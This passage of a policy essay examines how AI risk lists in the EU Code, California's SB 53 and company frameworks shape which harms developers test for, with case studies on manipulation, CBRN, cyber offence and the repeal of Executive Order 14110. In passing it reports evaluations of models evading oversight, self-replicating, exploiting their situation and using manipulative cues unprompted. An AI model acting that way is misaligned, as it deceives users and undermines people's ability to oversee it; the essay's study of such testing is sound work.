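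For a novel harm, F is high because nobody yet knows what to test for, and n may be low because the product may change before the rule is finished. If only three models raise the problem in its original form, the rule takes 250 days to produce and saves only 75. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours a general duty for new harms, at least until regulators have seen enough cases to write something more exact. This is a real drawback of relying on lists alone, because developers have the least guidance on new harms.

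Kaplow's condition, however, concerns how often the law applies, not how often disasters happen. Many chatbot releases raise the question of emotional dependence, so once researchers can define and measure it, the condition favours naming it too. Kaplow also treated how detailed a law is as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A list of twelve named risks can be as much a rule as a list of four, although it costs more to write and apply. The enforceability argument therefore supports naming risks but only weakly supports keeping the list short.

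A political version of the argument does favour short lists. Anthropic proposed civil penalties for developers that skip a required evaluation, rising with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. It also proposed ways for an agency to block unsafe models. One option would limit that power to specified violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk in one of the four categories. Legislators who would refuse a power to stop a model's release over any harm to society may accept one limited in this way. However, the agency could not use this power against an unlisted harm, however well documented. The developer could still face legal action, because Anthropic would leave in place state laws and lawsuits outside the federal scheme.

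Naming a risk makes it easy to check that a test exists, but checking that the test is any good is much harder. Under the EU Code, developers define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. Henry Papadatos, who supports the Code, acknowledged this weakness in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He contrasted it with American aviation rules, which accept less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. Company frameworks can be looser still. Coggins and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion about OpenAI's in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the framework's standard for safeguards on high-capability models "super vague".

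Even so, a defined threshold can have consequences. In April 2025, OpenAI described a "Critical" level of cyber capability and said it would halt development of any model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its model Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards.

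The threshold was one pressure on OpenAI, which also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI can also change the framework, because it is the company's own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra neared the threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent in compute overhead. Under a statute, the company being restrained would at least not be the one deciding whether to revise the threshold.

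### Gaps in company frameworks

In July 2025, two days after the Code's publication, Papadatos argued that no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four systemic risks on the European list. Anthropic's did not comprehensively manage cyber offence and did not address manipulation at all, while Meta's omitted loss of control. The list could therefore add subjects that some companies had left out. Papadatos also expected the Code to add steps that companies often skipped, such as modelling how a harm would come about and estimating its probability.

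This is the most direct evidence for the view that lists create testing, but it concerns what companies had written down, which may differ from what they tested.

The rules plainly shaped OpenAI's 2026 framework. It names all four European risks, including manipulation, a category OpenAI had dropped from its main framework a year earlier. Its entries for cyber offence and CBRN follow the Code's wording closely, and its entry for loss of control combines European wording with wording from California's statute.

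The lists had less effect on testing for manipulation. OpenAI estimated the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks that the Code specifies, but it called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and set no risk tiers for it, although the Code requires tiers for every specified risk. It said monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. This argument is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on networks of accounts that a laboratory can't easily reproduce, but less convincing for one-to-one persuasion, which testers can study by having a model talk to volunteers. The published document is only a summary, and the version sent to the AI Office may contain more. Still, outsiders can see the gap and ask about it because the Code names manipulation.

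The coverage argument is also in tension with the severity argument. A list adds the most testing where companies would otherwise do little, but a severity criterion tends to select risks that already worry them. Anthropic's proposal, for example, leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as manipulation, which Papadatos had found missing from Anthropic's own framework. If governments adopted only this proposal, they would secure tests for risks that leading developers already take seriously, but not for manipulation, which several had neglected. Anthropic may be right that manipulation is less likely to cause a catastrophe soon, which would make its list defensible on grounds of severity, but the list would still create less new testing than the European one.

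### Tools and skills that carry over

The last argument is that work on listed risks makes other tests easier, which is the case of k below zero in the multitask model. Reusing safeguards also saves work, and OpenAI expects many to carry over from one release to the next, so that most releases need little new stress-testing. That should free some people for other work, though OpenAI could equally assign them to the next listed risk.

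Software built to test for listed risks is the easiest thing to reuse for unlisted ones. Vanschoren described several shared platforms that run tests for very different harms. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect supports a wide range of models and includes benchmarks for cybersecurity and safeguards. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve hazards, including CBRN. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness was not designed for safety, but researchers have built safety benchmarks on it. A developer that adopts such a platform for a listed risk can add a test for bias with modest extra work.

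Expertise is harder to transfer. Vanschoren stressed that good tests need specialists, such as biologists for CBRN and security experts for cyber offence. Neither group is particularly skilled at judging whether a chatbot is making a teenager lonelier.

Elicitation methods, which draw out a model's best performance, are only partly useful for testing harms that the lists leave out. To find out what a determined attacker could achieve, OpenAI tests for its listed risks using a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. The same method would work for fraud or targeted harassment, which also involve someone trying to misuse the model. It would work badly for discrimination or emotional dependence, which arise when ordinary people use the public version normally. For those harms, testers need to know what the model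 typically does, with its safeguards on, over months of conversation.

The European Commission's Code similarly ties outside access to the systemic risks that a developer identifies. For each one, the developer must generally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who comes to study cyber offence may well notice something else. But outsiders who want to study a harm that the developer has not identified as systemic get no such access under the Code, and must use the public product or ask permission.

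Only evidence can show whether these savings lead to more testing of unlisted harms, as was true for British clinics that received bonuses for a fixed set of tasks. Vanschoren's account of the field gives reason for caution. One survey had already found 144 sets of safety tests, including many for bias and toxic content. The Code put more weight on security and misuse, so Vanschoren called for more research on the risks it specifies. If funders follow that advice, the list will create tests that would not otherwise exist. Research on bias could then gain from the new tools or lose researchers to the new subjects, depending on whether the funders bring in additional people.

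## The view that lists record what companies already tested

On a third view, lists change little about what companies test, because companies and researchers had settled on a few severe risks before officials wrote any of them down. A company that already tests for cyber offence has little new reason to do so when a rule lists it. In the multitask model, w₁ stays about the same, so the list neither displaces other testing nor adds any. Critics and supporters of short lists, by contrast, both assume that a list changes what companies test.

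Part of this view is a claim about dates, which is easier to check than what a company would have done without a list.

### Tests that came before rules

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, eleven months before the White House commitments. More than 50 took part, according to the system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and their work touched on all four risks that the EU Code specified in 2025. Testers put the same questions about CBRN weapons to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research. Security specialists found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at turning them into attacks. Testers concluded that it could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself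 to new servers and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at both.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) then proposed making such tests routine. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They listed nine dangerous capabilities and urged governments to write tests for extreme risks into regulation. Google DeepMind was already studying manipulation with a game called Make-me-say, in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

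| Date | Event | Origin | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2023 | Expert testing of GPT-4 | Company | CBRN, cyber, influence operations, self-replication, bias, privacy and others |
| May 2023 | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Researchers, many at AI companies | Nine dangerous capabilities |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Government and companies | Biological and cyber risks, societal harms such as bias |
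| September 2023 | Anthropic's first framework | Company | CBRN misuse, autonomous models |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Government | CBRN, cyber, evasion of human control |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Company | CBRN, cyber, persuasion, autonomy |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Governments and companies | Severe risks in general |
| November 2024 | First draft of the EU Code | Appointed experts | Six risks, including manipulation and discrimination |
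| July 2025 | Final EU Code | Appointed experts | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Legislature | CBRN, crimes and cyberattacks by unsupervised models, evasion of control |

Tests for CBRN and cyber risks came before the White House commitments. ARC tested for self-replication at least seven months before Executive Order 14110 mentioned evasion of human control. The longest gap is for manipulation, which Google DeepMind was studying 18 months before the first draft of the EU Code.

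Two entries fit this view less well. One is AI development. Shevlane and colleagues named it as a dangerous capability, and OpenAI promised in December 2023 to track it, but these were plans for tests, not tests already done. The other is California's clause on crimes by unsupervised models, which has no close counterpart in any of these company documents. Legislators seem to have taken it from criminal law.

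A company might also test early because it expects a rule. This probably does not explain the GPT-4 tests, because Shevlane and colleagues noted that the draft EU AI Act of the time concentrated on "high-risk" applications. A developer preparing for that law would have had more reason to test those applications for unfairness than to test whether a model could help with pathogens. Government pressure is harder to rule out as a reason for later company documents. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) seven weeks after the executive order and presented it as one more way of meeting its July commitments.

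The early tests were also limited. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, and OpenAI said its expert testing was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. The dates are good evidence of where the subjects on the lists came from, but much weaker evidence that companies would have kept testing those subjects, or tested them as thoroughly, if no rule had followed.

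### Tests that never reached the lists

GPT-4's system card covered twelve areas, including false statements, privacy, bias, economic effects and users' overreliance on the model. OpenAI had automated safety tests that it could rerun on each version, and these checked for content that broke its policies, such as hate speech, advice on self-harm and illicit advice. Its work on weapons and hacking relied on experts' judgement. Shevlane and colleagues likewise wrote that existing tests across the field measured bias, truthfulness and toxicity, and that very few aimed at extreme risks.

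A list that simply recorded what companies were testing in early 2023 would therefore have had bias and toxic content near the top. The actual lists include only a small part of that testing, which leaves open who chose that part and why.

OpenAI chose its categories in its December 2023 framework, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. It had announced similar plans that autumn in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. It wanted a minimal set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It also gave practical reasons for the grouping. Separate categories let it use specialists and design safeguards for each field, and it wanted "a relatively compact set". It thought the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep searching for unknown risks. Work on bias and false statements continued outside the framework.

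The EU Code's four specified risks closely match the four categories OpenAI chose in 2023. OpenAI's "model autonomy" included self-replication and automated AI research, which the Code places under loss of control. But by July 2025, when the Code came out, OpenAI had dropped persuasion, the category that matches the Code's manipulation risk, so the Code's list is closer to OpenAI's 2023 categories than to the ones it was then using. Either the European drafters made their own judgment about manipulation and disagreed with OpenAI, or they kept an early OpenAI choice that the company no longer believed in.

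### Borrowing between lists

Some of the borrowing is explicit. In 2025, OpenAI said its five criteria for tracking a risk drew partly on Meta's framework, and its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. It also said its choice of risks drew on feedback from industry bodies and the US government, and on "relevant legal and policy mandates", where appropriate. So by then, rules were shaping company lists as well as being shaped by them.

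In the final EU text, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the drafters said they chose the four specified risks partly by "taking into account international approaches", as the AI Act required. They also defined "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best, so a testing method that spreads among a few companies can become part of the Code's standard for good work. They limited this effect by often requiring the state of the art, which they defined as going beyond best practice.

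The people involved also overlap. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter said they had experience in industry, academia and policymaking. One of the drafters, Yoshua Bengio, co-authored *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The Code's appendix of capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk has counterparts for eight of the nine capabilities in that paper, including long-term planning and a model's ability to detect when someone is testing it, but not for political strategy. The appendix also has entries that the paper lacked, such as capabilities that could cause serious infringements of fundamental rights.

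ARC's evaluation team, which had tested GPT-4, later became METR. METR introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023, and in 2025 it published the template based on the EU Code. These connections mean that the lists are not independent of one another, but they don't imply anything improper. Few people knew how to test for these risks in 2023, and the Code would have been worse if its drafters had avoided all of those people.

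Lawmakers borrowed the companies' method of judging risk as well as the risks they tested for. Companies' early frameworks already used capability thresholds when the EU Code and California's law adopted them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argued that such criteria suit some risks poorly, including risks to fundamental rights, because a model's performance alone does not reveal them. For example, a landlord may use a mediocre model to reject tenants unfairly. Once regulators had adopted thresholds designed for weapons and hacking, this kind of harm was harder to include, regardless of how important people thought it was.

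### How far company frameworks agree

METR published its first survey of company frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three months after sixteen companies promised in Seoul to evaluate their models for severe risks. Only three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published detailed policies before they signed. By the December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had frameworks. METR's summary of the threats that each one covers gives these totals:

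| Subject | Frameworks out of 12 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, alone or with other CBRN weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | All except Naver and Cohere, though Cohere covers malware |
| Automated AI research or loss of control | 8 | All except Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | Google DeepMind and NVIDIA |
| Discrimination | 2 | Cohere and NVIDIA |

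Agreement on CBRN and cyber capabilities has lasted. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reported in August that nearly all published frameworks set triggers for those capabilities. Companies have also defined some risks in similar ways. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Anthropic and Google both asked whether a model could help non-experts obtain and use CBRN weapons, and there was similar guidance from the US standards agency NIST and in the EU AI Act.

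The view that lists record practice therefore fits CBRN and cyber offence well, loss of control fairly well, and manipulation badly. Some companies had studied manipulation by 2023, but only two of the twelve frameworks covered it five months after the EU Code came out. More companies may have been testing for it, but the European drafters clearly went beyond what most companies had committed to.

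### Other reasons to test

Companies also have reasons to test that have nothing to do with lists, and these could produce the same pattern.

Customers are one influence on what companies test. OpenAI chose the areas for its GPT-4 testing partly based on where users had shown more interest in applying language models. METR observed that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise domain-specific risks more than catastrophic ones, and NVIDIA's risk categories depend partly on a model's intended use. A bank that buys a model to sort loan applications will want to know whether it discriminates, and is less likely to ask whether it could help someone make nerve agents.

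The threat of lawsuits may explain why the same two frameworks cover discrimination. Cohere's refers to an "illegal discriminatory outcome" and NVIDIA's to "unlawful discrimination". Both describe the harm in terms of existing law, so neither company needed an AI rule to have a reason to test for it. Concern for its reputation could explain OpenAI's early tests for hate speech, since one offensive reply can embarrass a company within hours.

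Researchers' interests also influenced what companies tested. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", and that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Shevlane and colleagues cited a 2022 survey in which 36 per cent of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. People with that belief would want to build tests for extreme risks whether or not a government asked.

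Finally, companies tend to use the tests they can get. The developer used 50 hacking challenges from Irregular, a specialist firm, for the cyber section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) set one of its warning levels at a safety score of 0.6 on CyBench, an existing benchmark, while conceding that cyber risk is much broader than its tests. The methods available also influenced what researchers proposed. Shevlane and colleagues left out structural risks, which depend heavily on wider social and economic forces, partly because testing a model reveals less about them.

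These explanations lead to different predictions. If customers drive testing, companies with different products should test for different things. If the available methods drive it, tests for a harm should multiply soon after someone publishes a benchmark that is cheap to run. If lists drive it, tests for the listed harms should cluster around the dates when rules take effect, even at companies whose customers have no interest in those harms.

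### Copying or agreement

Suppose the view is right and each rule did little more than copy company practice. The companies' first choices could still persist. OpenAI and Anthropic pick a few risks in 2023, partly for practical reasons. Officials consult those frameworks when writing rules, and companies then consult the rules when writing or revising their frameworks, as OpenAI did in 2026. Each act of copying is sensible and each rule has a small effect, so a study of one company before and after one rule would find little. But a harm the first companies left out would still be missing from the lists years later.

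Another explanation is that everyone lists the same risks because those risks are the worst. Agreement is good evidence for this only if the organisations reached it independently. Suppose ten organisations each have a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a risk belongs on a short list, and the odds beforehand are even. If all ten independently say yes, the odds that it belongs there rise to nearly 4,800 to 1, but if nine of them copied the first, the odds are only 7 to 3. The real lists fall somewhere between these two cases. New York's definition, for example, is nearly a copy of California's, so it adds almost no evidence that California chose well.

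Shared details can help to identify copying if they are arbitrary. The severity of biological weapons would explain why many lists include them, but not why the lists would all adopt the same unusual threshold or odd grouping. Even then, two lists can share a grouping without either having copied the other. Most lists group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks together, as governments did long before these lists existed.

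Changes to the lists are more informative. If the writers are tracking severity, they should add and remove risks as the evidence of harm changes. If they are copying, they should keep risks listed after the reasons for including them have gone, and new evidence about an unlisted harm should have little effect on the list. Cyber offence is a poor test case because models have become so capable at it that it would stay listed under either explanation. Manipulation is a better test case. If companies that had dropped it or never covered it add it to their frameworks without citing new evidence of harm, they are probably following the Code.

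Researchers could also convene a panel of specialists in public health, insurance, consumer protection and security who have never worked at AI companies or helped draft these rules. The panel would rank possible harms by probability and severity before seeing any existing list. If it put the same few risks at the top, the case that the lists match simply because people agree on the main risks would be much stronger. If it ranked an unlisted harm above manipulation or radiological weapons, that harm's absence from the lists would need another explanation, and researchers could check whether the first companies had omitted it because it was hard to measure.

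## Does listing or delisting a risk change what companies test?

If lists only record what companies already do, adding a risk to a list or removing it should have little effect on how much companies test for it. Critics and supporters of short lists both expect testing to increase when a risk is added and decrease when it is removed. Manipulation is the best case for checking this, because companies and rule-makers have added and removed it several times since 2023. Two smaller cases also help. OpenAI downgraded nuclear and radiological weapons in April 2025, and President Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 ended a federal list of three dangerous capabilities.

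### OpenAI drops persuasion

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion at four levels. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A "medium" one matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source. A "high" model would match a "country-wide change agent", and a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Testers can check the lower two levels by showing people human-written and model-written texts, but the upper two have no obvious human comparison. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored medium or below in every tracked category once safeguards were in place.

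By April 2025, recent OpenAI models had reached medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release. OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people used its models.

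OpenAI's main reason for delisting persuasion was that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI also said that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on C2PA, a body that sets standards for recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject. This second reason concerns who should reduce the risk, but does not explain why OpenAI should stop measuring it. A better reason came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

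The timing made some people suspicious. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Under the old rules, a rise in the persuasion rating from medium to high would have blocked a release. But the same revision let OpenAI release "high" models with sufficient safeguards. Had persuasion stayed on the list, a high rating would have required OpenAI to build those safeguards and show that they worked, though it would not by itself have blocked a launch.

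Testing did follow the list here, but OpenAI wrote the list itself. It decided to stop the tests and rewrite the list at the same time, so the rewriting was not a separate cause. OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' persuasiveness outside the framework. The episode is better evidence on whether expecting a rule leads a company to keep a risk on its list. A month earlier, the third draft of the EU Code had kept manipulation among its mandatory risks, and OpenAI dropped the category anyway.

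### Google DeepMind and xAI report manipulation tests

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final EU Code. Its first framework, of May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations for harmful manipulation, including work with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

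Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave results that November from a study of 610 people recruited through an online platform. Some discussed an assigned topic with a chatbot over several turns, while others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Google told the chatbot to push a particular position and gave it optional manipulative techniques. The researchers measured people's opinions before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

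They compared the groups using an odds ratio. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who talked to the chatbot signed the petition, compared with 20 per cent of those who read the flashcards. The odds of signing are 30 to 70 for the chatbot group and 20 to 80 for the flashcard group, so the ratio is (30/70) ÷ (20/80), or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot worked no better than the flashcards.

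Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models, and neither came near the level at which Google would raise an alert. But if about 200 people talked to each model, the difference in signing rates would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real gain of five points.

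In a second test, one chatbot played a user with a decision to make and Gemini played the adviser. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when Google had asked it only to help the user decide. Outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful answers.

Google's timing and its use of the Code's term for the risk suggest that the Code played a part. But a study with hundreds of people and an ethics review takes months to prepare. Google also based its account of the harm on research from 2024, and was already studying manipulation with the Make-me-say game in 2023. Google DeepMind (2025) said the new framework drew on work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and "evolving best practices". The most likely explanation is that Google already had the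 research under way, and the Code or its drafts gave it a further reason to turn the research into a regular test before release.

Google DeepMind has kept testing for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has 15 pages on manipulation, 12 on CBRN and 7 on cybersecurity. Page counts are a crude measure, since a study of human behaviour takes more explaining than a score on a hacking test, but 15 pages is clearly more than a token mention.

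xAI took a cheaper approach. It was not among the two companies whose frameworks covered manipulation in METR's survey of December 2025, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on "harmful manipulation" and cites the company's framework as the basis for it. The test is MakeMeSay, which xAI took from OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, published in December 2024. It resembles the game Google used, but the target is another model and the player has only 15 turns. OpenAI's test thus stayed in use at a competitor a year after OpenAI had dropped the category it was built for.

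Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model this bad at a simple game probably poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. One score is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the target was an older, smaller Grok model, and tricking it may have little to do with changing a voter's mind. Grok 4.20 also beat Grok 4 on the hacking tests and most of the biology tests, so its lower score in the game could mean that xAI failed to draw out its full ability. Since the card includes a score for Grok 4, xAI may have been running the test before it added manipulation to its framework.

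### OpenAI's 2026 framework

OpenAI named manipulation again on 28 May 2026, thirteen months after dropping it, in a new Frontier Governance Framework that covers exactly the four risks the EU Code specifies. OpenAI said the new framework explains how it meets legal requirements, and that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the new framework and consider changes in the law, among other things, when they review it each year.

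In 2025, OpenAI decided that persuasion did not belong on its own list of risks. It later included manipulation in the framework, which it wrote to satisfy regulators, but gave no new evidence there that persuasion had become more dangerous. This is the clearest case of a rule putting a risk back on a company's list.

The effect on testing is much less clear. OpenAI wrote one short paragraph on manipulation, with no tiers, but described three tiers for each of the other risks. The CBRN tiers run from a model that gives little more help than a search engine to one that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's whole approach to manipulation is "exploratory", but so are its loss-of-control tiers, except those dealing with AI self-improvement, and it still wrote those exploratory tiers down.

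OpenAI attributed this to the "nascency" of manipulation as a systemic risk. That explanation fits poorly with its history, because it published four levels of persuasion in 2023 and rated models against them until 2025. OpenAI called the thresholds speculative at the time, but they could have been a starting point for tiers in 2026.

OpenAI's wording may have come from Google. Six weeks earlier, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had described research on manipulation as "nascent" and its own threshold as "exploratory and subject to further research", adding that it "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI used almost the same phrases and applied them to "this risk tier", although its text contains no such tier. The two companies may instead have drawn on a common source. The full version that OpenAI prepares for the EU's AI Office may also define a tier that the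 public summary leaves out.

OpenAI's definition of the risk also fits its preference for monitoring after release, because its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Code's entry also covers attempts to manipulate high-stakes decision-makers, and monitoring for campaigns might miss a private conversation with one official.

The EU's AI Office has also discussed monitoring with the companies that signed the Code. At a Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, they discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessments. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* described this information as a possible complement to pre-release evaluations. That gives some support to OpenAI's use of monitoring, but not to replacing tests with it.

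| Date | Company | Manipulation on its list? | What it published about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2025 | OpenAI | Yes, with four levels | Tests including MakeMeSay; recent models had reached "medium" by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No | No more assessments before release; research and monitoring continue |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3 Pro) | Yes, exploratory | 610-person study: more persuasive than flashcards, no significant change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, below the alert level |
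| April 2026 | xAI (Grok 4.20) | Yes | MakeMeSay: won 8 per cent of games, against 13 per cent for Grok 4 |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Yes, but no tiers | Names no manipulation test and prefers monitoring after release |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind (Gemini 4 Argon) | Yes | 15 pages, including a threshold assessment and independent outside testing |

### More testing without stronger refusals

A company can measure a risk carefully but do little to reduce it. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether recent models would try to talk people into harmful positions on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for persuasion, even without any trick to get around its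 safeguards.

Of these three companies, only Google listed manipulation in its own framework at the time. OpenAI had removed it and Anthropic had never included it, yet their models refused far more often than Google's.

Google's thresholds probably explain part of this. Google DeepMind's current framework treats a model that reaches none of them as acceptable to release. Gemini 3 Pro fell well below the manipulation threshold, so listing the risk led Google to measure the model's persuasive power but didn't oblige the company to make the model refuse. OpenAI's refusals may owe more to its general rules for model behaviour, which it said would cover political manipulation once it had removed the category. The Gemini 4 Argon report follows the same pattern as Google's earlier one, with sections on cybersecurity and CBRN but none on manipulation in its chapter on safeguards against misuse.

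Kowal and colleagues measured whether models would try to persuade, while Google's study of people measured whether the models succeeded. A model that readily attempts harmful persuasion but does it badly would fail the first test and pass the second. Kowal and colleagues' results are also hard to compare with the low rate of harmful answers that Google's outside testers found, because the two groups used different prompts and grading methods. Counting tests is not enough to tell whether a list has made people safer, since that also depends on what the company did with the results.

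### Nuclear and radiological weapons

In 2023, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological weapons together with chemical and biological ones. It moved the nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category in April 2025, partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. OpenAI also argued that even a builder with perfect instructions would need fissile material and specialised equipment.

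OpenAI did not stop testing altogether. It said it would keep checking whether its models refused dangerous questions about building weapons. These checks show whether the safeguards work on the questions asked, but not how much a model could help someone who got past them. The EU Code then listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one risk. OpenAI's 2026 framework defines the risk as covering all four, as the Code does, but its upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI promised more research on radiological and nuclear threats and talks with national security officials, much as it had a year earlier.

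Google's testing shows that a developer can do more without access to secrets. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had experts try to extract useful help in all four fields and compared the answers with what a person could find on the web. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was new. Independent evaluators ran their own tests and rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, because its answers were not complete enough to give significant help. This fits OpenAI's point that nobody can fully study the subject in public, though a partial study still seems better than none.

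xAI used only biology and chemistry questions for its CBRN assessment. Three companies thus put the same four letters at the head of a section and tested different parts of them. A regulator who wants nuclear tests may have to ask for them by name, since a company can fill a CBRN section without any.

### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

The repeal of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 is a useful case because AI companies did not make that decision. If the order had been the main reason they tested for CBRN capabilities, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, some of those tests should have stopped after the repeal.

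Companies kept testing for CBRN and cyberattack risks. OpenAI kept biological, chemical and cyber capabilities on its main list three months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July comparison of companies' published tests, described an existing Google suite of 29 hacking and flaw-finding tasks and 50 newer challenges. Meta said it had evaluated whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks, but gave no numbers.

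Google then made its tests harder. By November, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the newer set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind had anticipated this and commissioned a more realistic set of 13 simulated attacks, none of which the model completed from start to finish. The company had a practical reason to pay for new tests, because it could soon no longer use the old ones to measure how dangerous its models were.

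The record on evasion of control is more mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category. It kept AI self-improvement on the main list but moved self-replication to the research category, saying it did not yet understand that threat well enough to track it most closely. It also began research on models that undermine their safeguards. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on recognising and exploiting details of its situation, where it passed 3 of 11 challenges, and on avoiding oversight, where it passed 1 of 4.

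Companies did become less consistent about publishing safety reports that spring. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a system card, despite promises to the Biden White House and at an international summit. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The repeal might have led companies to expect no complaints from Washington. But the order had required them to report to the government, not the public, and their promises to publish were separate from it. The lack of a system card is also weak evidence that a company skipped testing. Google later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks, so it must have tested the model for them at some point.

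The tests continued after the repeal, which fits the view that lists record what companies already test, at least for CBRN and cyber offence. They could also have continued because other lists had taken over. Companies still had their own frameworks, and anyone planning to sell in Europe could read the drafts of the EU Code. The repeal therefore removed one reason for testing but left several in place, so w₁ in the multitask model may have barely fallen.

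If the displacement view is right, repealing the order should have freed some effort for harms it had not named. Instead, the most visible change was a cut in testing for one of those harms, as OpenAI stopped its persuasion assessments within three months of the repeal. But so many other lists were in force or on the way that the repeal may have freed very little effort.

### What could have caused the changes

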